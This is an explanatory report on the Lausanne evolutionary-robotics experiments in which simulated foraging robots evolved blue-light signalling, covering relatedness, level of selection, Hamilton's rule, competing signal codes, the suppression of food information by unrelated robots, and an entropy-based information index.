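# Evolved suppression and falsification of food signals in robot colonies

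## The robots, the arena and the breeding cycle

Between 2007 and 2011 Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and colleagues in Lausanne, Switzerland, bred simulated robots that foraged for food and could switch on a blue light visible to other robots. When the members of a colony were clones, or when whole colonies competed to reproduce, the robots evolved to use the light in ways that helped their companions find the food. When unrelated robots competed individually, they evolved to shine less near the food than elsewhere. The researchers first called this behaviour deceptive and later described it as the suppression of information.

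Floreano worked on robotics at the EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Keller studied the evolution of social behaviour at the University of Lausanne, and Mitri wrote a doctoral thesis under both. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues reported the first experiments in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009), Mitri, Floreano and Keller returned to the unrelated robots to work out how their behaviour had come about. Mitri's thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), covers both sets of experiments and adds a third.

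The researchers wanted to know why an animal would give useful information to others when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. This is hard to study in living animals because signals leave no fossils, and the species with the richest social lives tend to have long generations and breed badly in the laboratory. Experimenters can breed simulated robots for hundreds of generations and read every value that reaches their sensors.

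### Breeding controllers

In evolutionary robotics, experimenters breed robots' control systems over many generations instead of designing them by hand. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and date the first experiments on autonomous robots to the early 1990s. The experimenter starts with a population of random genomes, each a string of characters that sets the parameters of one robot's controller. Each robot acts in its environment and earns a score. The experimenter forms the next generation from the genomes of the best scorers, with some mixing between parents and some random changes, and repeats the cycle.

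The experimenter chooses how the robots are scored but leaves their behaviour open, so the results can be surprising. In an earlier experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, small wheeled robots evolved to drive round a looping maze without hitting the walls. Although the score set no speed limit, the best robots settled at about half their maximum speed, and another hundred generations made them no faster. When the experimenters forced the speed up, the robots crashed because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and detected the walls too late. Similarly, in the light experiments, no robot gained or lost points for using its lamp, so any role the lamps took on came from their effect on where other robots went.

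### Cues and signals

This report uses two terms from the study of animal behaviour, cue and signal. A cue is a feature of behaviour that informs others although it did not evolve to do so. Laidre and Johnstone give the example of a mouse rustling in the undergrowth in *Animal signals* (2013). The noise is a by-product of foraging, but a predator can use it to find the mouse. A signal is a behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others, and it works because their response has evolved as well. The scent trails that ants lay to guide nestmates to food are signals.

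Following the theorist Scott-Phillips, Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, distinguishes signals from cues by asking whether the sender's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver and whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected by that behaviour. The behaviour is a signal if both answers are yes and a cue if only the second is. If only the first is yes, Scott-Phillips calls it coercion, as when one animal shoves another.

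Neither question concerns what the sender intends, so both can be applied to a machine with a few dozen connections. Other writers define signals differently. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) describes them as intentionally produced. Laidre and Johnstone require that a signal benefit both parties on average, whereas Mitri allows for signals that evolved because they harm the receiver. The choice of definition matters in the dispute, covered later, over whether "deception" is the right word for what the robots did.

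Signals and responses are each useless without the other, so it is hard to see how either could come first. The usual answer is that a signal starts as a cue. Mitri gives the example of an injured bird, whose awkward movements are a cue to any predator looking for easy prey. Once predators reliably go after birds that move like that, a healthy bird can gain by faking an injury to lead a predator away from its young, and the cue becomes a signal. The robots' light could in principle become a signal in the same way, since lamps that flash at random still show where robots are.

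### The arena

The arena is a square, 3 metres by 3 metres. It holds two objects of 10 cm radius, one called food and the other poison. They stand near opposite corners, each 1 metre from its corner. Both glow red all the time, and robots can see the glow from anywhere in the arena. The objects look the same from a distance, but the food stands on a disc of grey paper and the poison on a disc of black paper, each 25 cm in radius. A robot has to drive onto the paper to find out which object it has reached.

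Each robot is round, with a radius of 6 cm, and moves on two tracks that turn independently, forwards or backwards. Its 360-degree camera detects red and blue light, and infrared sensors between the tracks detect the colour of the floor. A translucent ring around the body is either off or lit blue. The light looks the same on every robot, so a robot cannot recognise a relative or direct its signal to one robot and not another.

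A robot gains one point for every time step it spends on the grey paper, called "food", and loses one for every time step it spends on the black paper, called "poison". Robots do not use up the food, and the poison only lowers their score.

Switching on the blue ring doesn't lower a robot's score either, but having other robots nearby can. Floreano and colleagues arranged the space around the food so that at most eight of a colony's ten robots could feed at once, and the robots sometimes pushed one another off. The dimensions are consistent with this limit, since robots pressed against the food have their centres 16 cm from its middle, and a circle of that radius has just enough room for eight of them. A robot in a second row would have its centre about 25 cm from the middle, just where the grey paper ends.

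If all ten robots find the food and take equal turns, each feeds for 80% of the remaining time, whereas a robot with fewer competitors might have fed for all of it. A robot whose light draws others to the food therefore helps them but lowers its own score, and nothing else in that score makes up for the loss. The loss presumably comes late in a trial, once most of the colony has arrived, because the third robot at the food interferes with the others much less than the ninth. Mitri and colleagues note that producing light did not itself lower a robot's score, but sharing the information did. Whether selection favours sharing despite this loss depends on which robots benefit and which compete with each other, and the researchers varied both across four treatments.

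### The controller

A small neural network turns what a robot senses into what it does. The network runs once every 50 milliseconds. Its settings stay fixed for the robot's life, so the robot learns nothing from experience and any improvement has to come from breeding.

In the version of Floreano and colleagues, the network has ten inputs, eight of them from the camera. The controller divides the panoramic image into four 90-degree quarters and computes the average amounts of red and blue in each, scaled to between 0 and 1. The other two inputs indicate food and poison. When the floor sensors detect grey paper, the food input jumps to 1. After the robot leaves the paper, this value is multiplied by 0.95 at every step. The poison input works the same way for black paper. These decaying values are the robot's only memory. They fall to about 0.36 after one second and below 0.05 after three.

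There are three outputs, one for each track and one for the lamp. Every input connects directly to every output, which makes 30 connections, and each connection has a weight between −1 and 1. To compute an output, the controller multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

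output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

The sign of each track's output sets the track's direction, and the size of the output sets its speed. The lamp is on if its output is greater than 0 and off otherwise. Because the hyperbolic tangent preserves sign, the lamp is on exactly when the weighted sum is positive.

The genome stores the 30 weights one after another in 8 bits each, for a total of 240 bits. Each weight can take one of 256 values spread from −1 to 1. The science writer Zimmer (2007) pointed out in *Evolving Robotspeak* that this allows 2²⁴⁰ different controllers, a number with 73 digits. One run of evolution tries at most half a million of them.

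The example below shows that a small change can alter what the lamp does. The weights and sensor values are invented. For simplicity, all four quarters of the image share one weight for red and one for blue, though in a real genome the weights can differ between quarters.

| Input to the lamp | Invented weight | Value on open floor | Value on the food disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, four quarters added | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
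| Blue light, four quarters added | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Food | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Output after tanh | | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| Lamp | | on | off |

On open floor, the red and blue light push the sum above zero, so the lamp is on. On the food disc, the additional red light would by itself raise the sum to 0.65, but the food input is now 1 and its weight of −0.9 brings the sum below zero, so the lamp goes out. On the poison disc, with the same amount of red and blue light, the sum would be 0.75 and the lamp would stay on. A single negative weight therefore makes this robot shine everywhere except at the food. When the robot drives off the food disc and the red light returns to its open-floor value, the fading food memory keeps the lamp off for another 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds.

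Such a weight could evolve in a single step. If the controller reads the 8 bits as an ordinary binary number (the published descriptions do not specify the code), flipping the first bit shifts a weight by about 1. One mutation could change a food weight from 0.1, which leaves this lamp on at the food, to −0.9, which turns it off. The reverse mutation is just as likely. The wiring does not bias the robots towards showing or hiding the food, and a robot that hides it needs no representation of other robots or of what they might do.

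### One generation

Each population consists of 1,000 robots in 100 colonies of ten. In the first generation, every bit of every genome is random, so the robots' behaviour is effectively random.

Each colony goes through ten trials. In each trial, the ten robots start at random positions in the arena and have one minute (1,200 time steps of 50 milliseconds) to find the food and stay there. A robot's performance is the sum of its points over the ten trials, and a colony's performance is the average of its members' performances.

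Under individual-level selection, the experimenters then rank all 1,000 robots and keep the genomes of the best 200, whichever colonies they came from. Under colony-level selection, they keep the genomes of all the robots in the best 20 colonies, which also makes 200. The program draws random pairs of parents from this pool and can draw the same genome repeatedly. With a probability of 0.05, the two parental genomes cross over, swapping everything beyond a randomly chosen point. The program keeps one of the two resulting genomes. Finally, each of its 240 bits flips with a probability of 0.01.

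At these rates, most offspring are slightly mutated copies of one parent. Crossover occurs only 5% of the time, while mutation flips an average of 2.4 bits per new genome and leaves only about 9% of new genomes untouched. Mutation therefore keeps damaging good controllers a little in every generation, however long selection has been at work.

The program creates a generation of unrelated robots by producing 1,000 new genomes and distributing them at random among 100 colonies. For clones, it produces 100 genomes and copies each ten times. The cycle repeats for 500 generations. The researchers ran 20 replicates of every treatment, each starting from new random genomes, to distinguish what evolves regularly from what evolved once by chance.

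Floreano and colleagues disabled the blue lamps in control colonies and found that robots in all four treatments evolved to find the food quickly, drive to it and stay. More than half reached it within the first 30 seconds of a trial. This ability matters to how robots use their lamps, because until they can find the food, they don't crowd around it and have nothing worth hiding.

### Where the descriptions disagree

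The published accounts differ. Floreano and colleagues give ten inputs, 30 weights, 240 bits and a crossover probability of 0.05, and the network diagram in their supplement also has ten inputs. Mitri's thesis gives 11 inputs, 33 weights, 264 bits and a crossover probability of 0.2, as do Mitri and colleagues. The second chapter of the thesis applies this later description to the 2007 experiments themselves, with the same replicate counts and the same correlations. Two different set-ups would hardly have produced identical results, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Neither text explains the difference.

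The extra input is a "bias" fixed at −1, which Mitri added so that a robot would do something even when it sensed nothing. Without it, a robot with no light in view and no memory of either disc has a weighted sum of zero, so it stands still with its lamp off. This can seldom happen in an arena where the red glow reaches everywhere, except perhaps when other robots block the view. The bias also gives the lamp a default setting that does not depend on what the robot sees, which may make some lighting habits easier to evolve. At either crossover rate, most offspring have a single parent. These differences seem unlikely to reverse a result, but anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to choose which version to follow.

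The scores raise a similar problem. Floreano and colleagues report a mean performance of 259.6 that appears in the thesis as 0.43, on a scale where 1 means spending every time step at the food. The first figure is about 600 times the second, but a trial has 1,200 time steps and ten trials have 12,000, so 259.6 can't safely be read as a literal count of time steps at the food. Treatments can still be compared within one publication, because all its scores share a scale.

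### From simulation to hardware

All of the evolution took place in computer simulation because physical trials would have taken too long. Each replicate runs 100 colonies through ten one-minute trials per generation for 500 generations, a total of 500,000 minutes. One real arena running day and night would need nearly a year for a single replicate and 19 years for the 20 replicates of one treatment, even without stopping for dead batteries.

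The simulator modelled the physics of a real mobile robot called the s-bot. Simulations of this kind include mass, friction and collisions, so the robots take up room, bump into one another and block the view. Mitri argues that this realism was useful. The team included such features because real robots have them, without expecting them to shape communication, and some turned out to matter a great deal. The clearest example is the limited room at the food. If the model had treated robots as points, ten of them could have occupied the food at once, and drawing others there would have carried no penalty unless somebody had added one explicitly.

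Floreano and Keller warn that evolution exploits the peculiarities of its environment, and that controllers evolved in a simulator that omits relevant physics often work badly in the real world. To check for this problem, the researchers loaded genomes evolved in simulation into real s-bots. Floreano and colleagues report that these robots behaved the same way as their simulated counterparts.

The hardware test was modest. The 2007 paper supports it with a film and a photograph of robots glowing blue around the food, but gives no scores from the real arena to compare with the simulated ones and does not specify which treatments supplied the genomes. The photograph fits robots that had evolved to light up at the food. It is unclear whether the team also ran the unrelated robots, which evolved to go dark there. The test makes it believable that the simulator reproduced driving, seeing and flashing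 roughly correctly, but the findings about what evolved, and how often, come from the simulation alone.

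## Relatedness and the level of selection

Whether selection favours a lamp that guides others to food depends on how closely the members of a colony are related and on whether the experimenters choose parents robot by robot or colony by colony. Floreano and colleagues varied these two settings independently. The two settings are easy to confuse because both affect how much a robot benefits when its companions do well, but they apply at different points in the breeding cycle.

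In these experiments, relatedness (r) is the probability that the robot receiving a signal is a clone of the robot sending it. It is 1 in a colony of ten copies of one genome and 0 in a colony of ten robots drawn at random from the new generation.

Relatedness counts only genetic similarity above the population average. After a few hundred generations, all 1,000 robots in a population may descend from a handful of ancestors and share most of the bits in their genomes, yet two of them can still have a relatedness of zero. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) calls a team genetically heterogeneous when its members are, on average, no more similar to each other than to robots in the rest of the population. "Unrelated" has the same meaning here.

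The level of selection describes whose score decides which genomes the experimenters keep: the robot's own or its colony's average.

In nature, high relatedness and colony-level selection tend to occur together. An ant colony is a family, and it prospers or fails largely as a unit. With robots, the experimenters could vary the two independently, giving four treatments: clones selected as colonies, clones selected as individuals, unrelated robots selected as colonies, and unrelated robots selected as individuals. Each treatment had 20 replicates with working lamps and 20 with the lamps disabled, for a total of 160 runs of evolution.

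Each treatment needed its own control because the four differ in how well they produce foragers, even with the lamps disabled. A population of clones contains only a tenth as many genomes as a population of unrelated robots, but each genome is tested in ten robots. In the controls, clones selected as colonies scored highest and unrelated robots selected as colonies scored lowest. The two treatments with individual-level selection fell in between and did not differ measurably from each other. Comparing the treatments directly would therefore confuse the effect of the lamps with these differences.

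The set-up also rules out reciprocity and reputation as reasons for helping, because the robots could not tell one another apart or remember past encounters. Floreano and colleagues point out that humans, by contrast, communicate with non-relatives even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, perhaps because they return favours and care about their reputations.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection should favour a behaviour that helps others at a cost to the individual performing it. The condition is now called Hamilton's rule:

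rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is the relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are measured in reproductive success, and the robots' points can serve as that measure. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that selection acts on a behaviour through its direct effect on the individual and its indirect effect on relatives, who are more likely than average to carry the same genes.

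Each time a genetic variant makes a robot light up at the food, the variant's carriers as a group lose c points. They get something back only if the robot that benefits is also a carrier. A clone of the sender is certain to be one, but a random member of the population carries the variant only as often as any other robot does. Benefits to random members therefore go to carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, which doesn't change the variant's share of the population. This is why r measures similarity above the average. The benefit b is weighted by r, and the variant spreads if rb is greater than c.

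As an invented example, suppose five robots are feeding and one has its lamp on. The light attracts a sixth robot, which would otherwise have found the food ten seconds later. Ten seconds is 200 time steps, so the newcomer gains 200 points. It also gets in the way, so each of the five robots already there loses 10 points.

The signalling robot loses 10 points. The benefit to the others, b, is 160 points, because the newcomer gains 200 and the other four feeders lose 40 between them. Selection therefore favours the light among clones, where rb is 160, and works against it among unrelated robots, where rb is 0. The threshold is a relatedness of 10/160, or about 0.06, so with these numbers even a small chance of helping a clone would be enough for selection to favour signalling.

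The light brings the colony no net gain when the food is already full. Suppose that eight robots occupy all eight places, 200 time steps remain, and the light attracts a ninth robot that would not otherwise have found the food. If the nine take equal turns, each feeds for eight-ninths of the time and earns about 178 points. The signaller loses about 22 points, and the other seven feeders together lose about 156. Subtracting their loss from the newcomer's 178 points leaves a benefit of 22, which equals the signaller's loss. Even among clones, rb is then no greater than c, because the colony already had as many robots feeding as the food allows. Any time lost to shoving would make the light a net loss. If this is roughly right, signalling helps a colony of clones mainly early in a trial, while there is still room at the food.

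The breeding procedure uses these points to choose parents. Under individual-level selection, a genome carried by ten clones can enter the pool of parents up to ten times. If a clone loses a few points by lighting its lamp but lifts several others above the cut-off, the genome has more copies among the parents. The robots do not have to recognise their relatives for this to happen, because only relatives are there to see the light.

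Mitri cites theoretical work showing that when offspring stay close to their parents, as in many natural populations, increased competition between related neighbours can cancel out the advantage of helping kin. The robots avoided this problem because they interacted within their colonies but competed for places in the next generation across the whole population.

### Selecting whole colonies

Colony-level selection can favour the same light even among unrelated robots. In the example with five feeding robots, the newcomer gains 200 points from the light and the five feeders lose 50 between them, so the colony's total rises by 150 and its average over ten robots by 15. The experimenters keep either all ten genomes or none, so the signalling robot's own loss of 10 points makes no difference. Its genome reproduces if the colony ranks among the best 20, which the light makes more likely.

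*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes selection in general as having two parts. Individuals that help do worse than others in their group, but groups with more helpers do better than groups with fewer. Helping can spread if the between-group effect outweighs the within-group effect. Colony-level selection of robots is an extreme case because a robot's rank within its colony has no influence on whether it reproduces, so there is no within-group effect.

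Selecting unrelated robots as teams is inefficient, though, because a robot that never lights up gains as much from a well-informed colony as the robot that showed the others the food. Waibel and colleagues (2009) noted that good genomes can end up in bad teams, and vice versa, to explain why this treatment did worst in their simple foraging task. The same problem would also explain the treatment's low score in the dark.

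Biologists disagree about how to describe such cases. According to *Price's equation made clear*, kin selection and group selection are two ways of looking at one process. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, replies that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule does not always predict the direction of selection correctly. The same evolved behaviour in the robots can be described in either way. One can say that selection between colonies favoured helpers, or that lighting up did not, on balance, reduce a robot's own reproduction when that reproduction depended on its colony's average.

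### A direct test with robots

Researchers cannot determine b and c directly from the light experiment, because both depend on how many robots are already feeding and on how other robots react to blue light. Waibel, Floreano and Keller used a task without lamps in which they could set both values (*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, 2011).

Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to the white wall of a simulated arena half a metre wide. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for an item. A robot that kept the reward earned c points. If it shared the reward, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally. Sharing should evolve whenever relatedness, r, is greater than c/b.

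The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five values of c/b and evolved 20 populations for each combination, 500 in all, over 500 generations. They measured altruism as the proportion of delivered items that robots shared, which started at about one half because the first genomes were random. The proportion rose almost to 1 where r was greater than c/b and fell almost to 0 where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, it did not move consistently in either direction, and the populations drifted much further apart than in the other combinations. This drift is good evidence for the rule, which predicts no selection for or against sharing when r equals c/b.

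This agreement was partly expected, because the researchers had arranged the rewards so that costs and benefits added up, with a shared item worth the same however many other robots shared theirs. A textbook model with such rewards would follow the rule. It was less clear whether the rule would hold given the complicated genetics of a neural network, where one connection can affect several behaviours. The rule predicted every transition, even though mutations often had large effects that depended on other genes. When the researchers introduced mutations into evolved robots, the effect of a mutation depended on another part of the genome in almost 60% of cases, and over 40% of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter.

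Field studies rarely produce such clean results. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that Hamilton's rule has had few empirical tests, and hardly any in vertebrates that breed cooperatively. Waibel and colleagues observe that the costs and benefits of a natural behaviour are often hard to measure because they depend on what others are doing. This is also true of the blue lamps, since a light at the food has no value if no robot approaches blue, and each additional arrival probably does more harm than the one before. The 2011 experiment makes it reasonable to apply Hamilton's reasoning to the lamps, but the light experiment is not a numerical test of the rule.

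### What the lamps added

In three of the four treatments, robots with working lamps outperformed the controls. The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals, which did worse with lamps than without. Mitri's thesis gives the size of the differences, averaged over the last 50 generations. Each difference was statistically significant across the 20 replicates (p < 0.01).

| Colony members | Selected as | Effect of working lamps on performance | Where robots lit up |
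|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | +14.1% | Near the food in 12 replicates, near the poison in 8 |
| Clones | Individuals | +16.7% | Near the food or, less often during a visit, near the poison |
| Unrelated | Colonies | +7.1% | Near the food or, less often during a visit, near the poison |
| Unrelated | Individuals | −4.7% | Away from the food |

Either high relatedness or colony-level selection was enough to make the lamps useful, as expected from the reasoning above. Robots hid the food only when they competed individually and their companions were unrelated. Clones selected as individuals had the largest percentage gain from the lamps, although they started from a lower score in the dark than clones selected as colonies.

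Unrelated robots selected as colonies showed a smaller gain, perhaps because selecting whole colonies is an inefficient way to choose good genomes. Floreano and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Two codes

The robots that helped each other did so in two ways. Among clones selected as colonies, robots in 12 replicates lit up mostly near the food, and those in the other eight lit up mostly near the poison.

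To tell the codes apart, Floreano and colleagues took the proportion of time that robots had their lamps on at the food and subtracted the proportion at the poison. A result of 1 means the robots always signalled at the food and never at the poison, and −1 means the opposite. To test how robots responded, the researchers placed each one 50 cm from a stationary robot with its lamp on and checked after ten time steps, or half a second, whether it had moved closer or further away.

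Robots responded to blue light according to what it signalled, approaching it in all 12 replicates with a food signal and avoiding it in seven of the eight with a poison signal. Across the 20 replicates, the more robots preferred to light up near the food, the more blue light attracted them (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.81 for clones selected as individuals and 0.60 for unrelated robots selected as colonies.

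A warning at the poison can guide robots to the food because the arena contains only two red objects. A robot that approaches red light but avoids blue will tend to end up at the one without blue light, which is the food. Either code is honest in the sense that a robot responding in the usual way goes to the food.

Replicates that used the food code performed about a third better than those that used the poison code, with mean performances of 259.6 and 197.0 on the scale of the 2007 paper. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this is because robots can signal continuously while they feed, and because their blue light remains easy to see even when the crowd around the food hides its red glow. A robot warning of the poison loses a point for every time step it stays on the black paper, so fewer robots are in a position to give the warning as the colony gets better at foraging.

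Despite such a difference, the better code never replaced the worse one in this treatment during the last 200 of the 500 generations. A code has two halves, the signal and the response to it, and a switch requires changing both. In a colony of clones that light up at the poison and avoid blue, a mutation that makes them light up at the food instead drives them away from it, while one that makes them approach blue gathers them at the poison. Either change alone lowers the colony's score, so selection removes it before the other can follow. A genome would have to acquire both changes at about the same time.

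Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height represents performance. Each code is a peak, with a valley of poor performance between them. Selection moves a population uphill from its current position, which may not lead to the highest peak. Floreano and colleagues compare the result to the dialects of the honeybee dance, as an example of how accidents of evolutionary history shape communication.

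The valley was shallower in some treatments than in others. Among clones selected as colonies, robots using the poison code had their lamps on for 82.3% of the time they were detecting poison, compared with only 18.3% for clones selected as individuals and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected as colonies. In the last 200 generations, three populations of clones selected as individuals and one population of unrelated robots selected as colonies switched from the poison code to the food code. A population that hardly uses its code loses little when a mutation disrupts it. Four switches are not many, but they all occurred where the poison signal was weak, which is consistent with this explanation.

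### Unrelated robots selected as individuals

The fourth treatment produced neither code. In all 20 replicates, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. Hamilton's rule accounts for part of this. When r is 0, a robot's genome gains nothing from the points its light brings to other robots, but the robot still loses points by attracting a competitor. In the example with five feeding robots, selection would favour turning off the lamp because this would save the robot 10 points, even though it would deprive unrelated robots of 160.

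Breeding from the highest scorers can leave a population with a lower average score than one without lamps, because individual-level selection favours robots that do better than their competitors, and a trait can help them do so while making every robot worse off. Waibel and colleagues demonstrated such a decline in 2009 with unrelated robots that pushed tokens to a wall. Small tokens needed one robot and large ones at least two. For 300 generations, the two robots that delivered a large token received five points each, and the robots evolved to collect mostly large tokens. The researchers then changed the rule so that all ten team members received one point for a large token, whether or not they had helped. Robots that concentrated on small tokens, whose points they kept for themselves, now outscored their team-mates. Selection favoured them, the collection of large tokens collapsed, and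 the teams' overall performance fell.

Robots were still attracted to blue light at the end in 17 of the 20 replicates, which was harder to explain. If robots light up away from the food, others should evolve to ignore or avoid blue. At least 17 of 20 replicates would have ended in attraction only about once in 800 experiments if attraction and avoidance had been equally likely.

Floreano and colleagues proposed that the attraction to blue light was left over from an earlier stage. In the first generations, robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding the food, they gathered around it, which concentrated blue light there even though no robot was signalling. Robots that approached blue light therefore found the food sooner, and the attraction spread. The researchers mention a separate experiment in which robots forced to flash at random did evolve an attraction to blue. Once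 most robots approached blue light, the researchers argued, lighting up far from the food could evolve as "a deceptive strategy for decreasing competition near the food."

If blue light had become a poor guide, attraction to it should have faded. Floreano and colleagues found a statistically significant decline over the last 200 generations (p < 0.05), which they took as support for their explanation, but they do not report its size.

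## Inadvertent information from random light

If the attraction to blue light was left over from an early stage of evolution, blue light must have been a useful guide to the food before any robot evolved to signal. Floreano and colleagues supported this idea by mentioning an experiment with randomly flashing lamps, but they gave its outcome in one sentence and published no data from it. Two years later, Mitri and colleagues reported such an experiment in full.

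The experiment used unrelated robots, selected as individuals, in 20 replicates of 500 generations each. At every time step, each robot's lamp came on with a probability of 0.5, whatever the robot sensed. No mutation could make a robot signal the food or hide it, so selection could only change how robots drove, including how they reacted to other robots' lamps.

In every generation after the second, blue light was significantly denser near the food than in the rest of the arena. After generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

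The researchers measured attraction with the same test as before, starting each robot near a stationary lit one. They counted an approach if the robot moved closer along both axes of the arena, a retreat if it moved further away along both, and neither otherwise. The response score is the number of approaches minus the number of retreats, divided by the number of tests (ten per robot). A robot that moved in a random direction would score zero on average, because a quarter of directions lead to an approach and a quarter to a retreat.

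The mean score from generation 9 onwards was 0.2, or two more approaches than retreats in every ten tests. This preference was mild but very consistent. The researchers report a sign test with p < 0.001 for each of those generations, which requires at least 18 of the 20 replicates to lean the same way. Blue and red light have separate weights in the genome, so an attraction to red would not automatically have produced an attraction to blue. If blue light had been useless, some populations should have drifted towards approaching it and others towards avoiding it.

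The result is also relevant to the question of how a signal and its response can evolve when each is useless without the other. The robots evolved a response even though they could not evolve a signal, because their random light already provided a cue.

The nine-generation figure comes from this experiment. The news feature *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (2009) describes this experiment and the one in which the lamps could evolve as though a single population had gone through both. *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) describes them separately.

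### Why the light is densest at the food

A robot's random flashes show where it is, though not what it senses. Robots that have found the food stay there, so they emit their light near the food.

Mitri and colleagues report that the food disc covers 2.4% of the arena, the poison disc another 2.4% and the remaining area 95.3%. A disc with a 25 cm radius covers only 2.2% of the full nine square metres. The published percentages match if they exclude a 6 cm strip along the walls, which the centre of a robot with a 6 cm radius cannot enter.

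Suppose eight robots are on the food disc, two are elsewhere and none are at the poison. If all ten flash equally often, the density of light at the food is proportional to 8/0.024, or about 333, and the density elsewhere to 2/0.953, or about 2.1. The light is therefore about 159 times denser at the food, and to equalize the densities, robots would have to flash 159 times less often there than elsewhere. The table gives the same calculation for smaller crowds. Its last column assumes that robots elsewhere have their lamps on half the time.

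| Robots on the food disc | Robots elsewhere | Density of light at the food, relative to elsewhere | Time lamps could be on at the food without making it brighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.4 times | 11.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 26 times | 1.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 159 times | 0.3% |

With eight robots feeding, 0.3% of the time is about four time steps in a one-minute trial. Halving the rate of flashing at the food would still leave the light there about 80 times denser than elsewhere, so a population cannot even out the light by flashing slightly less often there.

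The same arithmetic explains why the difference appeared so early. Robots spread evenly over the arena would each spend 2.4% of a trial on the food disc, or about 29 of its 1,200 time steps. Once they average more than that, randomly flashed light is denser at the food than in the arena as a whole, and two rounds of breeding from the highest scorers were enough to raise the average above that level.

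The researchers measured the concentration of light in much the same way. For each of the three areas, they divided the number of time steps robots spent there with their lamps on by the area's share of the arena. They then divided each result by the sum of all three, so the concentrations add up to 1. If light is spread evenly, each area scores one third. In the example with eight robots feeding, the food disc scores 0.994.

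Random flashing does little to hide the crowd. With eight robots at the food, on average four lamps are on at any moment and all eight are off together only once in 256 time steps, or about every 13 seconds. But a robot feeding alone is dark half the time.

Robots could also use blue light to identify the food from a distance, which they could not do by red light alone because the two red objects were identical. Early in evolution, robots that had only learned to approach red light probably gathered at both. As selection removed those that lingered on the black paper, crowds formed only at the food, and the blue light then marked its location.

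Bats that hunt insects at night give themselves away similarly, because other bats can hear the calls they use to find prey. *Group Hunting* radio-tracked several members of social groups of the bat *Molossus molossus* at the same time and found that they foraged together more than chance would predict. This fits the idea that bats follow one another's calls, though they could also stay together for other reasons. According to *Insectivorous bats integrate social information about species identity*, such eavesdropping is especially useful when prey is patchy and short-lived. The robots' food lasts for the whole trial, but there is only one patch of it.

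Mitri, Wischmann and colleagues (2012), in *Using Robots to Understand Social Behavior*, use the crowding at the food to argue that simulated robots can reveal effects that more abstract models overlook. In a simple mathematical model of signalling, a randomly chosen message gives the receiver no information. In the arena, the message also has a location, so even random light can indicate food when robots crowd around it. This is a good argument, but it supports including space in a model more than it supports using robots, because dots on a grid that stopped when they reached food would also concentrate their light there.

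### The information index

A searching robot receives only the amounts of blue in the four quarters of its camera image, so it cannot measure the density of light on a disc it has not reached. The area an object takes up in the image shrinks roughly with the square of its distance, so one lit robot 30 cm away fills about as much of the view as 44 would at 2 metres. A stray robot close by can therefore add more blue to the image than the whole crowd at the food, and even a large difference in density can be a fairly weak hint of where the food is.

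To measure how good the hint was, Mitri and colleagues devised the information index, which uses the same four quarters. At each time step until a robot reaches the food, they rank the quarters from most to least blue light and note the rank of the quarter containing the food. Over many time steps, this gives four proportions, from p₁, how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, to p₄, how often it lay in the dimmest.

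If blue light has nothing to do with the food, all four proportions are 0.25. The more unequal they are, the more the light tells a robot. The researchers measured this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a proportion of zero contributes nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when the food always has the same rank. It reaches its maximum when all four ranks are equally common, at ln 4, or about 1.39. The information index I is the fraction of this maximum uncertainty that the light removes:

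I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39

It runs from 0 to 1, and because it is a ratio, logarithms to any other base would give the same value.

In an invented example, the food lies in the brightest quarter 48% of the time and in the other three 27%, 15% and 10% of the time.

| Quarter of the view | Proportion of time steps with the food there (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest | 0.48 | 0.352 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.354 |
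| Third | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Dimmest | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.221 |

The entropy is 1.221, about 0.166 below the maximum, so the index is about 0.12. The actual populations reached the same value at generation 16 of the experiment with evolving lamps, before selection lowered it.

In this example, where the index is 0.12, a robot that always turned towards the brightest quarter would face the food's quarter nearly half the time, compared with a quarter of the time by guessing. The index stays fairly low even when light is a good guide to the food. If the food lay in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10%, the index would be only 0.32. Mitri gives a mean of just 0.16 for colonies of eight clones that had evolved to signal, measured at the end of their evolution.

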